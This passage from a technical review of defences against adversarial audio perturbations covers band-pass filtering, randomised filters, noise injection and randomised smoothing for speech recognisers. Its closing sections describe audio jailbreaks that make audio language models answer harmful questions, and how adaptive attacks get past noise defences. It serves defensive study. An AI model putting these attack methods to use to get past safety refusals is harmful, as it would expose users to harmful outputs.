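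They then attacked six of the retrained models with full knowledge of each. The attack calculates how to change the audio by working backwards through the recogniser. They extended this calculation through the filter, so the attack changes only frequencies that the filter keeps. They ran it on 20 recordings per model, for up to 1,000 steps each. The table gives the loudness of the successful perturbations as a segmental signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the average SNR over 16-millisecond pieces.

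| Band kept | Successful attacks | Segmental SNR | WER on benign speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300–7,000 Hz | 18 of 20 | 7.82 dB | 5.90% |
| 300–5,000 Hz | 18 of 20 | 7.55 dB | 5.94% |
| 300–3,000 Hz | 11 of 20 | 7.27 dB | 6.40% |
| 500–7,000 Hz | 20 of 20 | 8.45 dB | 6.50% |
| 500–5,000 Hz | 17 of 20 | 7.90 dB | 6.33% |
| 500–3,000 Hz | 12 of 20 | 7.39 dB | 7.09% |

Narrowing the band hardly changed the loudness of the successful perturbations. It differs by less than half a decibel between the widest band and the narrowest, and the whole column spans only 1.2 dB. The attack put more of the perturbation inside the band and still succeeded.

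Only the 3,000 Hz upper cut-off clearly reduced the number of successful attacks. With it, 23 of 40 attacks succeeded, against 73 of 80 at 5,000 and 7,000 Hz combined. Raising the lower cut-off from 300 to 500 Hz did not reduce successes, which went from 47 to 49 out of 60, and it added between 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points to the WER.

The filter may be weaker than even the 11 successful attacks out of 20 suggest. In their other experiments, Eisenhofer and colleagues allowed 2,000 steps, tried four step sizes and kept the best result for each recording. The choice of step size alone could change the number of successes from 31 to 49 out of 50 on the same model. A patient attacker would probably have succeeded more often against the 3,000 Hz models as well.

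### Removing what people cannot hear

The second filter in *DOMPTEUR* removes faint sounds inside the speech band. It uses the hearing model from the MPEG-1 audio standard, the family of formats that includes MP3. For each moment and frequency, the model estimates the level below which a person would hear nothing, taking account of louder sounds nearby. The filter compares the spectrum $S$ with these thresholds $H$ and builds a mask of zeros and ones:

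$$M(n,k)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } S(n,k)\le H(n,k)+\Phi\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad T=S\odot M$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the filter deletes every part of the sound where the mask is 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The margin $\Phi$, in decibels, sets how much the filter removes. At $\Phi=0$ it removes only what people cannot hear. At $\Phi=14$ it also removes sounds with up to five times the threshold amplitude, many of which a listener would notice. Unlike a band-pass filter, which deletes the same frequencies from every recording, this mask changes with the sound.

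Eisenhofer and colleagues trained a model for each margin, with the 200 to 7,000 Hz band-pass filter in place. They took 50 recordings of about five seconds and tried to get each one transcribed as "send secret financial report". They ran the attack twice against unmodified Kaldi, once with the perturbation confined to inaudible sound and once without that limit.

| Recogniser | Successful attacks | Mean segmental SNR |
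|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, plain attack | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB |
| Kaldi, inaudible attack | 37 of 50 | 8.71 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 3 | 50 of 50 | 0.85 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.14 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 13 | 2 of 50 | −13.71 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | none succeeded |

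The original inaudible attack never worked on the filtered models, because the mask deleted the sounds it relied on. But the attack that took the mask into account succeeded every time at $\Phi=0$, with a perturbation only 2.4 dB louder than the plain attack needed against Kaldi, so deleting inaudible sound alone did little to stop it. The attacks began to fail, and their perturbations began to drown out the speech, only when the filter also deleted faint sounds that people can hear.

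That protection raises the WER on benign speech from 5.55% with the band-pass filter alone to 6.10% at $\Phi=0$ and 7.83% at $\Phi=14$. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a margin $\Phi$ of at least 12 against an attacker with full knowledge, but warn that attacks using other recordings or target sentences might still succeed at 14.

Their headline figure is an average of 24.33 dB more noise in the attack at $\Phi=12$ than in the inaudible attack on Kaldi. That average is based on only two recordings, out of 50, for which the attack worked at that margin. The figures for $\Phi=6$ and $\Phi=9$, increases of 13 and 16 dB, are better evidence because they are based on 46 and 27 successes.

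An attacker may also pick a recording that has no speech in it. With music at $\Phi=6$, 45 of 50 attacks succeeded at a segmental SNR of 16 dB, and with birdsong 31 of 50 succeeded at −2 dB. The figure for music understates the distortion, because music varies more in level and this inflates the measure. Eisenhofer and colleagues judged the distortion about as strong as in the speech recordings. At $\Phi=12$, only three attacks on music and five on birdsong succeeded.

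They ran a listening test with 355 participants recruited online to find out what people notice. Each participant rated the sound quality of six sets of clips, two each of speech, music and birdsong, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each set contained the original recording, a deliberately noisy version, an inaudible attack on Kaldi, and attacks on the filtered models at $\Phi=0$, 6 and 12. They chose the recordings with the least noise at $\Phi=12$, which made the attacks harder to spot. The choice of clip explained 82% of the variation in ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong, and the result held across ages, first languages and listening devices.

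Those percentages include the original and the deliberately noisy clip, which ought to differ in any case, so they overstate how noticeable the attacks alone were. Participants could also replay the original next to each attack, while someone who overhears a single noisy clip may take it for a bad recording. Still, at $\Phi=12$ the perturbation typically has more than 30 times the power of the speech, so listeners would notice the noise.

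### Why retraining matters

The models in *DOMPTEUR* learned from filtered speech. Most defenders would rather put a filter in front of a recogniser they already have, and one further experiment shows how different that is. Eisenhofer and colleagues gave ordinary recordings, and the same recordings after the hearing filter at $\Phi=0$, to three models:

| Model | WER, ordinary recordings | WER, filtered recordings |
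|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi | 5.90% | 8.74% |
| Retrained with the hearing filter | 6.20% | 6.50% |
| Retrained with both filters | 6.33% | 6.10% |

Deleting inaudible sounds raised the unmodified model's WER by almost half. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that Kaldi relies on inaudible information when it transcribes. But WER may also have risen because the mask leaves gaps in the spectrum, and the unmodified model was not trained on speech with such gaps. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, the hearing filter raises WER by 2.84 percentage points without retraining and by about 0.6 with it.

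### Filtering in front of an existing recogniser

Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, describe an early test of low-pass filtering without retraining, done as a course project by Lemmond and Fitzgibbons at the University of Colorado, Colorado Springs. Against the Carlini and Wagner attack on DeepSpeech, the filter recovered the "original label" of 90.11% of the adversarial waveforms, but it noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary speech. It did better than the other methods the project tried, which included audio compression and noise reduction.

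Rajaratnam and colleagues don't give the filter's cut-off or say how large that drawback is. It is also unclear what a label means when the output is a sentence. If it means the exact transcript, the 90.11% figure is hard to reconcile with the test by Yang and colleagues, in which resampling to 8,000 Hz and back left at least two words in five wrong. The figure is a reason to try low-pass filtering, but it is too uncertain to rely on.

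Rajaratnam and colleagues used a band-pass filter to detect attacks on a classifier of spoken commands. They flagged a recording whenever the filter changed the recognised command. Among 1,800 attacked and 1,800 benign recordings, this method caught 40.6% of the attacks, and 97.3% of the recordings it flagged were attacks, which implies about 20 false alarms. It was the most precise of the six methods they tried, but it missed the most attacks.

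They then combined the six methods by vote and looked at the attacks that the vote missed. The perturbation had raised the average frequency of those recordings by 988 Hz, compared with 1,176 Hz for the attacks that the vote caught. The missed perturbations thus had more of their energy at the low frequencies that carry speech, where a filter cannot remove them without also removing speech.

Few tests have used current recognisers, and their results are mixed. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* includes a test on the smallest English version of Whisper. The attack adds 0.64 seconds of noise before the speech, which makes Whisper immediately output its end-of-transcript marker and leaves the transcript empty. Without a filter, every transcript was empty. An order-5 Butterworth filter with a cut-off at 7,000 Hz reduced the share of empty transcripts to 35%, but the same filter at 7,500 Hz had almost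 no effect. The lowest word error rate on attacked recordings was still 72%, with the cut-off at 6,500 Hz.

Stronger filtering worked less well. With the cut-off at 5,000 Hz, 55% of the transcripts were empty again. This doesn't fit the paper's suggestion that the attack relies on frequencies around 6,500 to 7,000 Hz, because a filter at 5,000 Hz weakens those frequencies even more and should have worked at least as well. Chance is a more likely cause, as most of the paper's results come from a single run. The filter did no measurable harm to benign speech, but the WER there was already 57% without it, so small losses would be hard to detect.

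Other recent attacks survive the loss of high frequencies. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) presents AudioShield, which adds perturbations to people's own speech so that commercial recognisers cannot transcribe their conversations. It held up well against resampling through 14,000, 12,000 and 10,000 Hz, the last of which removes everything above 5,000 Hz. A careless band-pass filter can also make recognition worse. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a filter with a randomly placed band raised the WER of VibeVoice-ASR on noisy but non-adversarial speech from 3.9% to 20.3%.

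### Changing the filter at random

An attacker can prepare for a fixed filter by including it in the calculation. Tao and colleagues tried to prevent this in *FIRM* by changing the filter constantly. They used a recursive filter, which computes each new sample from recent input samples and from its own recent outputs. Their default version is

$$y_i=c_0x_i+c_1x_{i-1}+c_2x_{i-2}+c_3y_{i-1}+c_4y_{i-2}$$

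where $x$ is the incoming audio and $y$ the filtered audio. For every output sample, the program draws five new random numbers between 0 and 1 and scales them to add up to 1. Each output is therefore a weighted average of its surroundings. Averaging leaves slow movements almost intact and flattens fast ones, so the filter weakens high frequencies, but its exact effect on any frequency keeps changing.

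The recogniser transcribes the recording twice, with and without the filter, and the program raises an alarm if the transcripts differ too much. In one example, the filter changed one word of a benign 24-word sentence, from "less" to "left". When the Carlini and Wagner attack had replaced that sentence with another, the filter restored all but four of the original words. Tao and colleagues ran each example ten times and chose the most frequent transcript.

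They compared the random filter with a fixed recursive filter on attacks against DeepSpeech and Lingvo. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked recording shows a bigger difference between its two transcripts than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Attack | Fixed filter | Random filter |
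|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, DeepSpeech | 0.991 | 0.972 |
| the same, prepared for the filter | 0.622 | 0.963 |
| Carlini and Wagner, Lingvo | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| the same, prepared for the filter | 0.711 | 1.000 |
| Hidden by masking, Lingvo | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| the same, prepared for the filter | 0.761 | 1.000 |
| Made to survive room echo, Lingvo | 0.879 | 0.965 |

The fixed filter worked as well as the random filter or slightly better against an unprepared attacker, except on the attack built to survive echo. It detected prepared attacks poorly, catching only 25% of them on DeepSpeech while flagging 10% of benign recordings. The random filter worked almost as well against a prepared attacker as against an unprepared one.

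That last result shows only that *FIRM* withstood one approximate attack. Working backwards through a filter that changes with every sample takes enormous computation, so Tao and colleagues used a shortcut. They sampled 1,000 random filters, found that a sample's influence mostly fades within 20 steps, and attacked a simpler filter with that short memory. They acknowledge that an attacker who modelled the randomness better might get past the defence.

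The random filter also badly distorts the transcripts of some ordinary speech. For DeepSpeech, Tao and colleagues flagged a recording when the WER between its filtered and unfiltered transcripts exceeded 93%, and this still flagged 5.7% of benign recordings. The filter changed almost every word in the transcripts of those recordings, which is acceptable when it is used to detect attacks but not when its output is used as the transcript. Lengthening the filter's memory from five random numbers per sample to eleven made detection worse on DeepSpeech, lowering the AUC from 0.972 to 0.893 for attacks not adapted to the filter.

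### Choosing the cut-offs

If the recogniser can be retrained, 200 to 7,000 Hz is a safe starting point, and the results in *DOMPTEUR* suggest that narrowing the band to 300 to 5,000 Hz loses almost no further accuracy. Neither band will stop an attacker who knows about it. The only reason to lower the upper limit to 3,000 Hz is to make such attacks fail more often, and that benefit has to justify the lost accuracy.

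The upper cut-off needs more care if the model is not retrained. DeepSpeech still worked without the frequencies above 4,000 Hz, but its accuracy collapsed without those above 2,000 Hz. If people will read the filtered transcript, it is therefore sensible to try upper cut-offs from 7,000 Hz down to about 4,000 Hz. The upper cut-off can be lower for an alarm, as can the sampling rate. In both cases the lower cut-off should be 200 or 300 Hz, since nothing in the evidence favours 500 Hz.

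A filter that keeps 300 to 5,000 Hz leaves 60 of Whisper's 80 mel bands, counting a band as kept if its centre falls within that range. Keeping 300 to 3,000 Hz leaves 47. As with resampling, the recogniser loses a smaller share of its mel bands than of the frequency range.

*The Voice on the Line* (2026) describes a voice agent that receives telephone calls as 8,000 Hz audio converted to 16,000 Hz, with steady noise at frequencies above the speech. The phone line has already removed everything above 3,400 Hz from callers' voices, so a low-pass filter at 3,800 Hz removes the noise and no speech. The filter does little against an attacker on the phone, though, because the line has also removed the perturbation's high frequencies. To disrupt the rest of the perturbation, the filter would have to cut into the narrow band that the line leaves, nearly all of which is needed for speech.

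The two cut-offs are best tested one at a time on benign speech, because they cause different mistakes. An upper cut-off that is too low blurs the hissing consonants. A lower cut-off that is too high weakens the hum of the voice that helps distinguish "b" from "p" and "d" from "t", so "bay" may be transcribed as "pay". If the WER rises sharply even with a band as wide as 200 to 7,000 Hz, the filter's order is worth checking before the cut-offs, because a very gentle slope also weakens speech well inside the band.

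## Noise injection: drowning the perturbation in random sound

Unlike a band-pass filter, random noise also disturbs the frequencies that carry speech. It adds a second disturbance that the attacker cannot predict and that is usually louder than the perturbation, which stays in the audio. This only helps if the recogniser can still transcribe the speech.

### Adding noise and measuring it

The usual choice is Gaussian noise. For each sample of the recording, the program draws a random number from a bell curve centred on zero and adds it to the sample. The standard deviation of the curve, $s$, sets the loudness, and about two thirds of the draws fall between $-s$ and $s$. Because the draws are independent, the noise has the same average power at every frequency and sounds like a steady hiss.

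The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) follows from $s$ and the typical amplitude of the speech:

$$\text{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\text{speech level}}{s}$$

Suppose the speech has a typical amplitude of 0.05 on the −1 to 1 scale and $s$ is 0.01. The ratio is 5, so the SNR is about 14 dB. Doubling $s$ lowers the SNR by 6 dB, so $s=0.02$ gives 8 dB. At $s=0.001$ the SNR is 34 dB and the hiss is faint. At $s=0.1$ the SNR is −6 dB, and the noise has twice the amplitude of the speech.

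Noise with the same $s$ masks a quiet voice more than a loud one. If the speech has a typical amplitude of only 0.01, noise with $s=0.01$ is as loud as the voice. Noise also masks an "f" or a "th" at a much lower $s$ than a vowel, because speech has less power at high frequencies, while the noise has the same power at all frequencies.

Part of the protection probably comes from the logarithm in the mel spectrogram. If a frequency band holds one unit of speech energy and the perturbation adds another, the energy doubles, which is a large change on a logarithmic scale. If noise has already added 100 units to the band, the same perturbation raises the energy by only about 1% on average. An attacker gets the most effect for the least sound in quiet bands, and those are the first that noise fills.

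### One noisy copy

The simplest defence adds noise once and transcribes the result. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, using 100 LibriSpeech recordings and two recognisers, DeepSpeech2 and a newer Transformer model. Noise with $s=0.001$ had little effect on either, and $s=0.1$ made both useless, with word error rates (WERs) of at least 70%. At $s=0.01$ the WER on benign speech rose from 10.9% to 20.9% for DeepSpeech2 and from 4.4% to 11.9% for the Transformer.

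Żelasko and colleagues recovered most of this lost accuracy by adding noise of random loudness to the training recordings, which brought the WERs with $s=0.01$ to 14.7% and 5.6%.

The noise has to be louder than the perturbation. An untargeted attack with perturbations of at most 0.001, a tenth of $s$, gave DeepSpeech2 a WER of 46.4% without noise and 31.3% with it. When the limit was 0.01, equal to $s$, the noise only reduced the WER from 97.5% to 90.6%.

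They also tried the targeted attack that hides its perturbation behind louder sounds. Without a defence, DeepSpeech2's transcript almost matched the attacker's text, with a WER of 5.1%. Adding noise, training with noise, or doing both raised this figure to between 80% and 87%, so most of the attacker's sentence was gone. But the WER against the true words stayed at 97% or more, so the defences recovered almost none of them.

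The Transformer was harder to protect. Its WER against the attacker's text rose from 4.0% to at most 26.4%, so the model still transcribed most of the attacker's words. Loudness probably explains this too, since the attack on the Transformer started with an amplitude cap of 0.75, compared with 0.01 for DeepSpeech2.

### Many noisy copies, one vote

With a single noisy copy, the result depends partly on chance, because one draw of the noise may hide a word that another would leave clear. Randomised smoothing reduces this effect by running the model on many noisy copies of the recording and choosing the most common output. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter formalised it in 2019 for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. If a recogniser of ten spoken commands outputs "stop" for 80 of 100 noisy copies and "left" for the other 20, the smoothed answer is "stop".

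Majority voting over noisy copies does not suit sentences, because the number of possible transcripts is practically unlimited. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so no transcript had a majority.

Suppose the noise makes 27% of words wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance of getting every word of a 20-word sentence right is then $0.73^{20}$, or about one in 540. Among 100 copies there will probably be no perfect transcript, let alone two that agree. But each word is right in most of the copies, so it makes sense to vote on the words one by one.

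ROVER (Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction) combines several transcripts into one by voting. The US standards institute NIST introduced it in 1997 to combine the outputs of different recognisers, and Olivier and Raj used it to combine many outputs of the same one. ROVER takes the first transcript as a base and aligns the second with it, much as in a WER calculation, but with the help of each word's timing in the audio. It then merges in the third transcript, and so on. This produces a row of slots, each holding the candidate words for one moment of the recording, with "no word" also counted as a candidate. ROVER then chooses the most frequent candidate in each slot.

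Suppose someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the program makes three noisy copies:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | turn | off | the | chicken | light |
| Copy 2 | turn | of | the | kitchen | light |
| Copy 3 | turn | off | the | kitchen | (no word) |
| Vote | turn | off | the | kitchen | light |

All three transcripts contain a mistake and no two agree, so a vote on whole sentences ends in a tie, but a word-by-word vote gives the right sentence.

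Olivier and Raj used DeepSpeech2, without retraining it, to compare the ways of voting. The WER was 27% with one noisy copy at $s=0.01$ and stayed at 27% with a sentence vote over 100 copies. Averaging the recogniser's letter scores over 100 copies before turning them into text lowered it to 25%. ROVER lowered it to 21% with eight copies and 20% with 16, with no further improvement at 32.

If the errors were independent, a vote over 16 copies would get about 96% of the words right. It actually gets 80%, which suggests that the noise hides mostly the same words in every copy. Voting removes mistakes that vary from copy to copy, but it cannot recover a quiet word that the noise always covers. DeepSpeech2 also gets about one word in ten wrong without any noise.

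The 16 copies fit into one batch on a graphics processor, so the recogniser need not take much longer. But the voting time grows faster than the number of copies, and the public ROVER program accepts at most 50 by default.

### How much smoothing helps

Olivier and Raj tried two ways to make the recogniser cope with noise. They trained DeepSpeech2 for one more pass over its training data with noise added. For recognisers that cannot be retrained, they used a classic noise-reduction filter, which estimates the ratio of speech to noise at each frequency and turns down the frequencies where noise dominates.

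They then attacked each version with the Carlini and Wagner method, adapted to the defence by averaging over 16 draws of the noise. This attack searches for the quietest perturbation that works, so the natural measure is the final SNR. Without a defence, DeepSpeech2 had a WER of 9.7% on benign speech, and the attack succeeded at an SNR of 27 dB. The table shows the results for the defended versions.

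| Version | Benign WER, s = 0.01 | Benign WER, s = 0.02 | SNR of attack, s = 0.01 | SNR of attack, s = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy copy | 27% | 63% | 15 dB | 10 dB |
| Vote over 16 copies | 20% | 50% | 15 dB | 10 dB |
| Noise training, one copy | 11% | 16% | 14 dB | 8 dB |
| Noise training, vote over 16 | 9% | 12% | 14 dB | 8 dB |
| Noise reduction, vote over 16 | 14% | 26% | 10 dB | 5 dB |

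One passage of the paper gives $s$ as 0.1 and 0.2, ten times the values in its tables. The tables must be right, because the same passage puts the noise at 10 to 14 dB below the speech for the lower setting. That fits $s=0.01$, whereas $s=0.1$ would drown out the speech in an ordinary recording.

With noise training and voting, the defence hardly reduces performance on benign speech at $s=0.01$ and reduces it by about two percentage points at 0.02. The attacker's perturbation has to be 13 or 19 dB louder, or about 4.5 or 9 times the amplitude, making it roughly as loud as the defender's noise. Olivier and Raj estimate that people find a perturbation hard to notice when the SNR is above 20 to 25 dB, so a listener should hear these louder perturbations.

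Voting improved the transcripts of ordinary speech but did not change the SNR that the attack needed. Much of the protection came from training with noise. Even with no noise added in use, a recogniser trained at $s=0.01$ forced the attack to an SNR of 19 dB, and one trained at $s=0.02$ forced it to 15 dB.

The noise-reduction filter looks even better in the last two columns, but it may be less effective than it appears. The attacker's program cannot compute gradients through the filter, so Olivier and Raj had the program assume that the filter leaves the audio unchanged. With a better approximation, the program might find quieter perturbations.

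All these attacks still succeeded. The transcripts differed from the attacker's text by 4% to 13%, and the word error rate against the true words was 100%. The defender benefits because the attacker has to add more noise.

Untargeted attacks are a bigger problem. At an SNR of 35 dB, an untargeted attack gave the undefended DeepSpeech2 a WER of 63%. With noise training and voting, the WER was 31% at $s=0.01$ and 34% at $s=0.02$, so doubling the noise did not help. At 30 dB, the WERs were 43% and 46% respectively. Olivier and Raj call the defence successful against all attacks with inaudible perturbations. That overstates the result, because a perturbation at 30 dB is hard to hear by their own standard, and the WER was still above 40%.

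### A guarantee, and how little it covers

Noise is the only one of the four transforms here that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the noisy copies of a recording give a good transcript, where "good" means that the WER against some reference text is below a chosen limit. Olivier and Raj prove that more than half of the noisy copies will still give a good transcript after an attacker adds any perturbation $d$ with

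$$\|d\|<R,\qquad R=s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\|d\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples of the perturbation. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so a fraction $p$ of the area under a bell curve lies below the point $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations above its centre. For $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28.

The proof represents every possible recording as a point in a space with one dimension per sample. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original recording, and adding a perturbation moves the whole cloud by a distance $\|d\|$. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between good and bad transcripts, at right angles to the move. If 90% of the cloud lies on the good side, this boundary is $1.28s$ from the centre, and the cloud has to move that far before half of it is on the bad side. With a boundary of any other shape,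 the attacker has to move the cloud at least as far.

Take $s=0.02$, $p=0.9$ and a five-second clip at 16,000 Hz, which has 80,000 samples. Then $R=0.02\times1.28=0.0256$. This is a total for the whole clip. Spread evenly, it allows each sample to change by

$$\frac{0.0256}{\sqrt{80{,}000}}\approx0.00009$$

or about three steps on the 16-bit scale. If the speech has a typical amplitude of 0.05, the perturbation is about 55 dB below it. The attack on the undefended DeepSpeech2 used 27 dB, which is about 25 times the amplitude, so the guarantee does not come close to covering it.

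Changing the numbers does not make the guarantee useful. If 99.9% of the noisy copies gave good transcripts, the limit would move only to about 47 dB. To cover 27 dB with $p=0.9$, the defender would need $s=0.5$, which is noise with ten times the amplitude of the speech. Longer recordings make the guarantee weaker because the same total is spread over more samples. For a 20-second clip, the limit is 61 dB.

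A defender also has to estimate $p$, which takes tens of thousands of transcriptions per recording, more than Olivier and Raj could run. Their procedure uses the recogniser's own voted transcript as the reference text, since nobody knows the true words in advance. The guarantee therefore limits how much the output can change but does not ensure that it is correct. In practice, the evidence that noise works comes from experiments such as those in the table, where it did much better than the guaranteed level.

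### Shaping the noise

White noise puts the same power everywhere, whether or not the perturbation is there. Several researchers have tried to place it better. (Adding noise to one frequency band at a time can also serve to detect attacks.)

Mendes and Hogan (2020), in *Defending Against Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples Using Proportional Additive Gaussian Noise*, targeted attacks that use louder sounds to mask the perturbation. These attacks keep the perturbation below the masking threshold, $\theta$, which the defender can calculate almost as well as the attacker from the incoming recording. For each short frame and each frequency, the defence draws a random amount from a bell curve with mean $3k\theta$ and standard deviation $k\theta$, and adds it to the strength of that frequency. The noise is therefore loudest where the attacker can add the most sound without it being heard.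 With $k=1/6$, the noise covers almost exactly the range from zero to $\theta$, because both ends are three standard deviations from the mean of $\theta/2$.

The effect of noise on the attack by Qin and colleagues against Lingvo depended on the noise level, set by $k$. With very little noise, the attack worked. With somewhat more, Lingvo returned empty transcripts for the attacked recordings, which blocked the targeted attack but did not recover the original speech. The speaker's words began to come back only at a higher level, and beyond that the noise also degraded the transcription of benign speech.

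At its best setting, the shaped noise gave a word error rate (WER), measured against the correct transcript, of 3.1% on benign speech and 19.4% on attacked recordings. MP3 compression gave 6.4% and 14.6%, and rounding every sample to the nearest multiple of 256 on the 16-bit scale gave 4.9% and 10.0%. Of the three defences, shaped noise had the lowest WER on benign speech but the highest on attacked recordings.

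Mendes and Hogan expected randomness to make their defence hard to plan for, but did not test this. It may not be, because the mean of the added amount is three times its standard deviation, so most of the addition is the same every time and an attacker can calculate it. They also acknowledge that an attacker could put the perturbation in audible parts of the spectrum, though people could then hear it.

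Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2022), in *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, added Gaussian noise to the recording's mel spectrogram instead of its waveform, then used a vocoder, a neural network that generates sound, to turn the result back into audio. Running this second network takes more computation than adding noise to the waveform directly, and they also retrained DeepSpeech2 to handle the vocoder's output.

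They compared it with randomised smoothing at an SNR of 15 dB, averaging over five copies. The table gives the WER against the true words. The two middle columns are for targeted attacks whose perturbation had to stay at least 20 or 30 dB below the speech.

| Defence | Benign | Attack at 20 dB | Attack at 30 dB | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 102.5% | 91.4% | 106.3% |
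| Smoothing | 15.7% | 72.9% | 24.9% | 43.8% |
| Vocoder only | 14.8% | 88.9% | 74.1% | 93.8% |
| Vocoder with mel noise | 16.0% | 54.0% | 29.2% | 56.3% |

Plain smoothing did better than mel noise against the quieter attack and Carlini and Wagner's attack, but worse against the loud one. Mehlman and colleagues suggest that ordinary noise overwhelms a perturbation well as long as the perturbation is much weaker than the noise. The comparison may be unfair to smoothing, because they describe retraining DeepSpeech2 only for the vocoders. Mel noise made no difference with a different vocoder that already resisted attacks well.

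They also shaped the noise, making it stronger in the lower mel bands, where the perturbations in 100 attacked recordings were strongest. Against the type of attack that had produced those recordings, which limits the total energy of the perturbation, shaping reduced the WER from 64.0% to 52.4%. But against an attack that caps the change to each sample, the WER was 65.6% with shaped noise and 25.8% with unshaped noise, which has the same power in every band. This fits Tao and colleagues' finding that such perturbations are spread evenly over frequencies. A defender who does not know which attack to expect is safer with unshaped noise.

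### Whisper and audio language models

Smoothing needs a recogniser that copes well with random noise, and Whisper does. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) added white noise as loud as the speech. The largest Whisper model's WER rose from 1.6% to 32.6%, while that of an older recogniser, trained on read speech only, rose from 2.4% to 89.1%. Yet an untargeted adversarial perturbation 35 dB quieter than the speech, with less than a fiftieth of its amplitude, raised the largest Whisper model's WER to 45.3%, more than the white noise did.

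They tested smoothing on Whisper base, one of the smaller models, against the same kind of attack:

| Noise | No attack | Attack at 40 dB | Attack at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| s = 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| s = 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

Noise at $s=0.02$ restored most of the accuracy lost to the attack, but almost tripled the error rate on ordinary speech. More noise made every figure worse. A larger Whisper model would probably lose less accuracy, as Olivier and Raj also expect, because larger models cope better with random noise. They do not say whether the attack averaged over the noise, so a more careful attacker might do better.

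For audio language models, the response matters as well as the transcript. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) recorded people reading 180 harmful questions and computed perturbations that made four models of their own answer them. The perturbations were extremely quiet, with average SNRs of 62 to 68 dB. As a defence, they tested white noise at four levels, adding it once per input and using no vote. The table gives the attack's success rate on questions that the model handled safely before the attack.

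| Underlying language model | No defence | Noise at 60 dB | 48 dB | 30 dB | 24 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 90.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Flan-T5, first trained to transcribe | 90.9% | 8.1% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Mistral | 93.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Mistral, safety-trained on text | 93.9% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Noise that no listener would notice stopped nearly all the attacks. This follows the same rule as before, since even the 60 dB noise is slightly louder than the perturbations. Many of the remaining harmful answers may not be caused by the attacks. When Peri and colleagues added noise to harmful questions that had no adversarial perturbation, the models gave a harmful answer to between 0.3% and 7.3% of them in at least one of three tries.

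The noise also made the models less useful. On 100 harmless questions, the share of helpful answers fell as follows:

| Underlying language model | No noise | Noise at 60 dB | Noise at 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, first trained to transcribe | 42% | 35% | 30% |
| Mistral | 79% | 70% | 71% |
| Mistral, safety-trained on text | 81% | 73% | 69% |

Peri and colleagues describe this loss as minimal, but a drop from 42% to 30% eliminates more than a quarter of the helpful answers. It would be odd, though, for noise at a thousandth of the speech's amplitude to lower helpfulness by seven to nine points, and with only 100 questions, some of that drop may be chance. Another language model judged the answers, which adds some error.

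An attacker who knew about the defence did much better. Against noise at 24 dB, the attack on the transcription-trained Flan-T5 model succeeded for 68% of the questions, but the perturbation was plainly audible, with an average SNR of 10 dB instead of 60 dB. The attack ran for only 100 steps and had no constraint to keep the perturbation quiet, so a longer attack with such a constraint could probably succeed more often and with a quieter perturbation.

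Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, tested the same idea on Qwen2-Audio with louder perturbations and much louder noise. They measured the share of jailbreaks the defence stopped, the WER on the clearer and harder halves of LibriSpeech's test recordings, and answer quality on a scale from 1 to 10. They also tested a noise-reduction program.

| Treatment | Jailbreaks stopped | WER, clearer speech | WER, difficult speech | Answer quality |
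|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 6.77 |
| Noise, level 0.02 | 97.6% | 7.3% | 21.3% | 5.96 |
| Noise, level 0.06 | 98.6% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 5.47 |
| Noise, level 0.10 | 95.9% | 27.9% | 58.1% | 5.25 |
| Noise reduction | 99.2% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 6.28 |

The quietest noise already stopped nearly every jailbreak, so the two louder levels only did harm. The lowest level tested was 0.02, and a lower one might have worked too. The figures for stopped jailbreaks are probably a little high, because the program that judged the answers looked for certain phrases and counted meaningless replies as safe.

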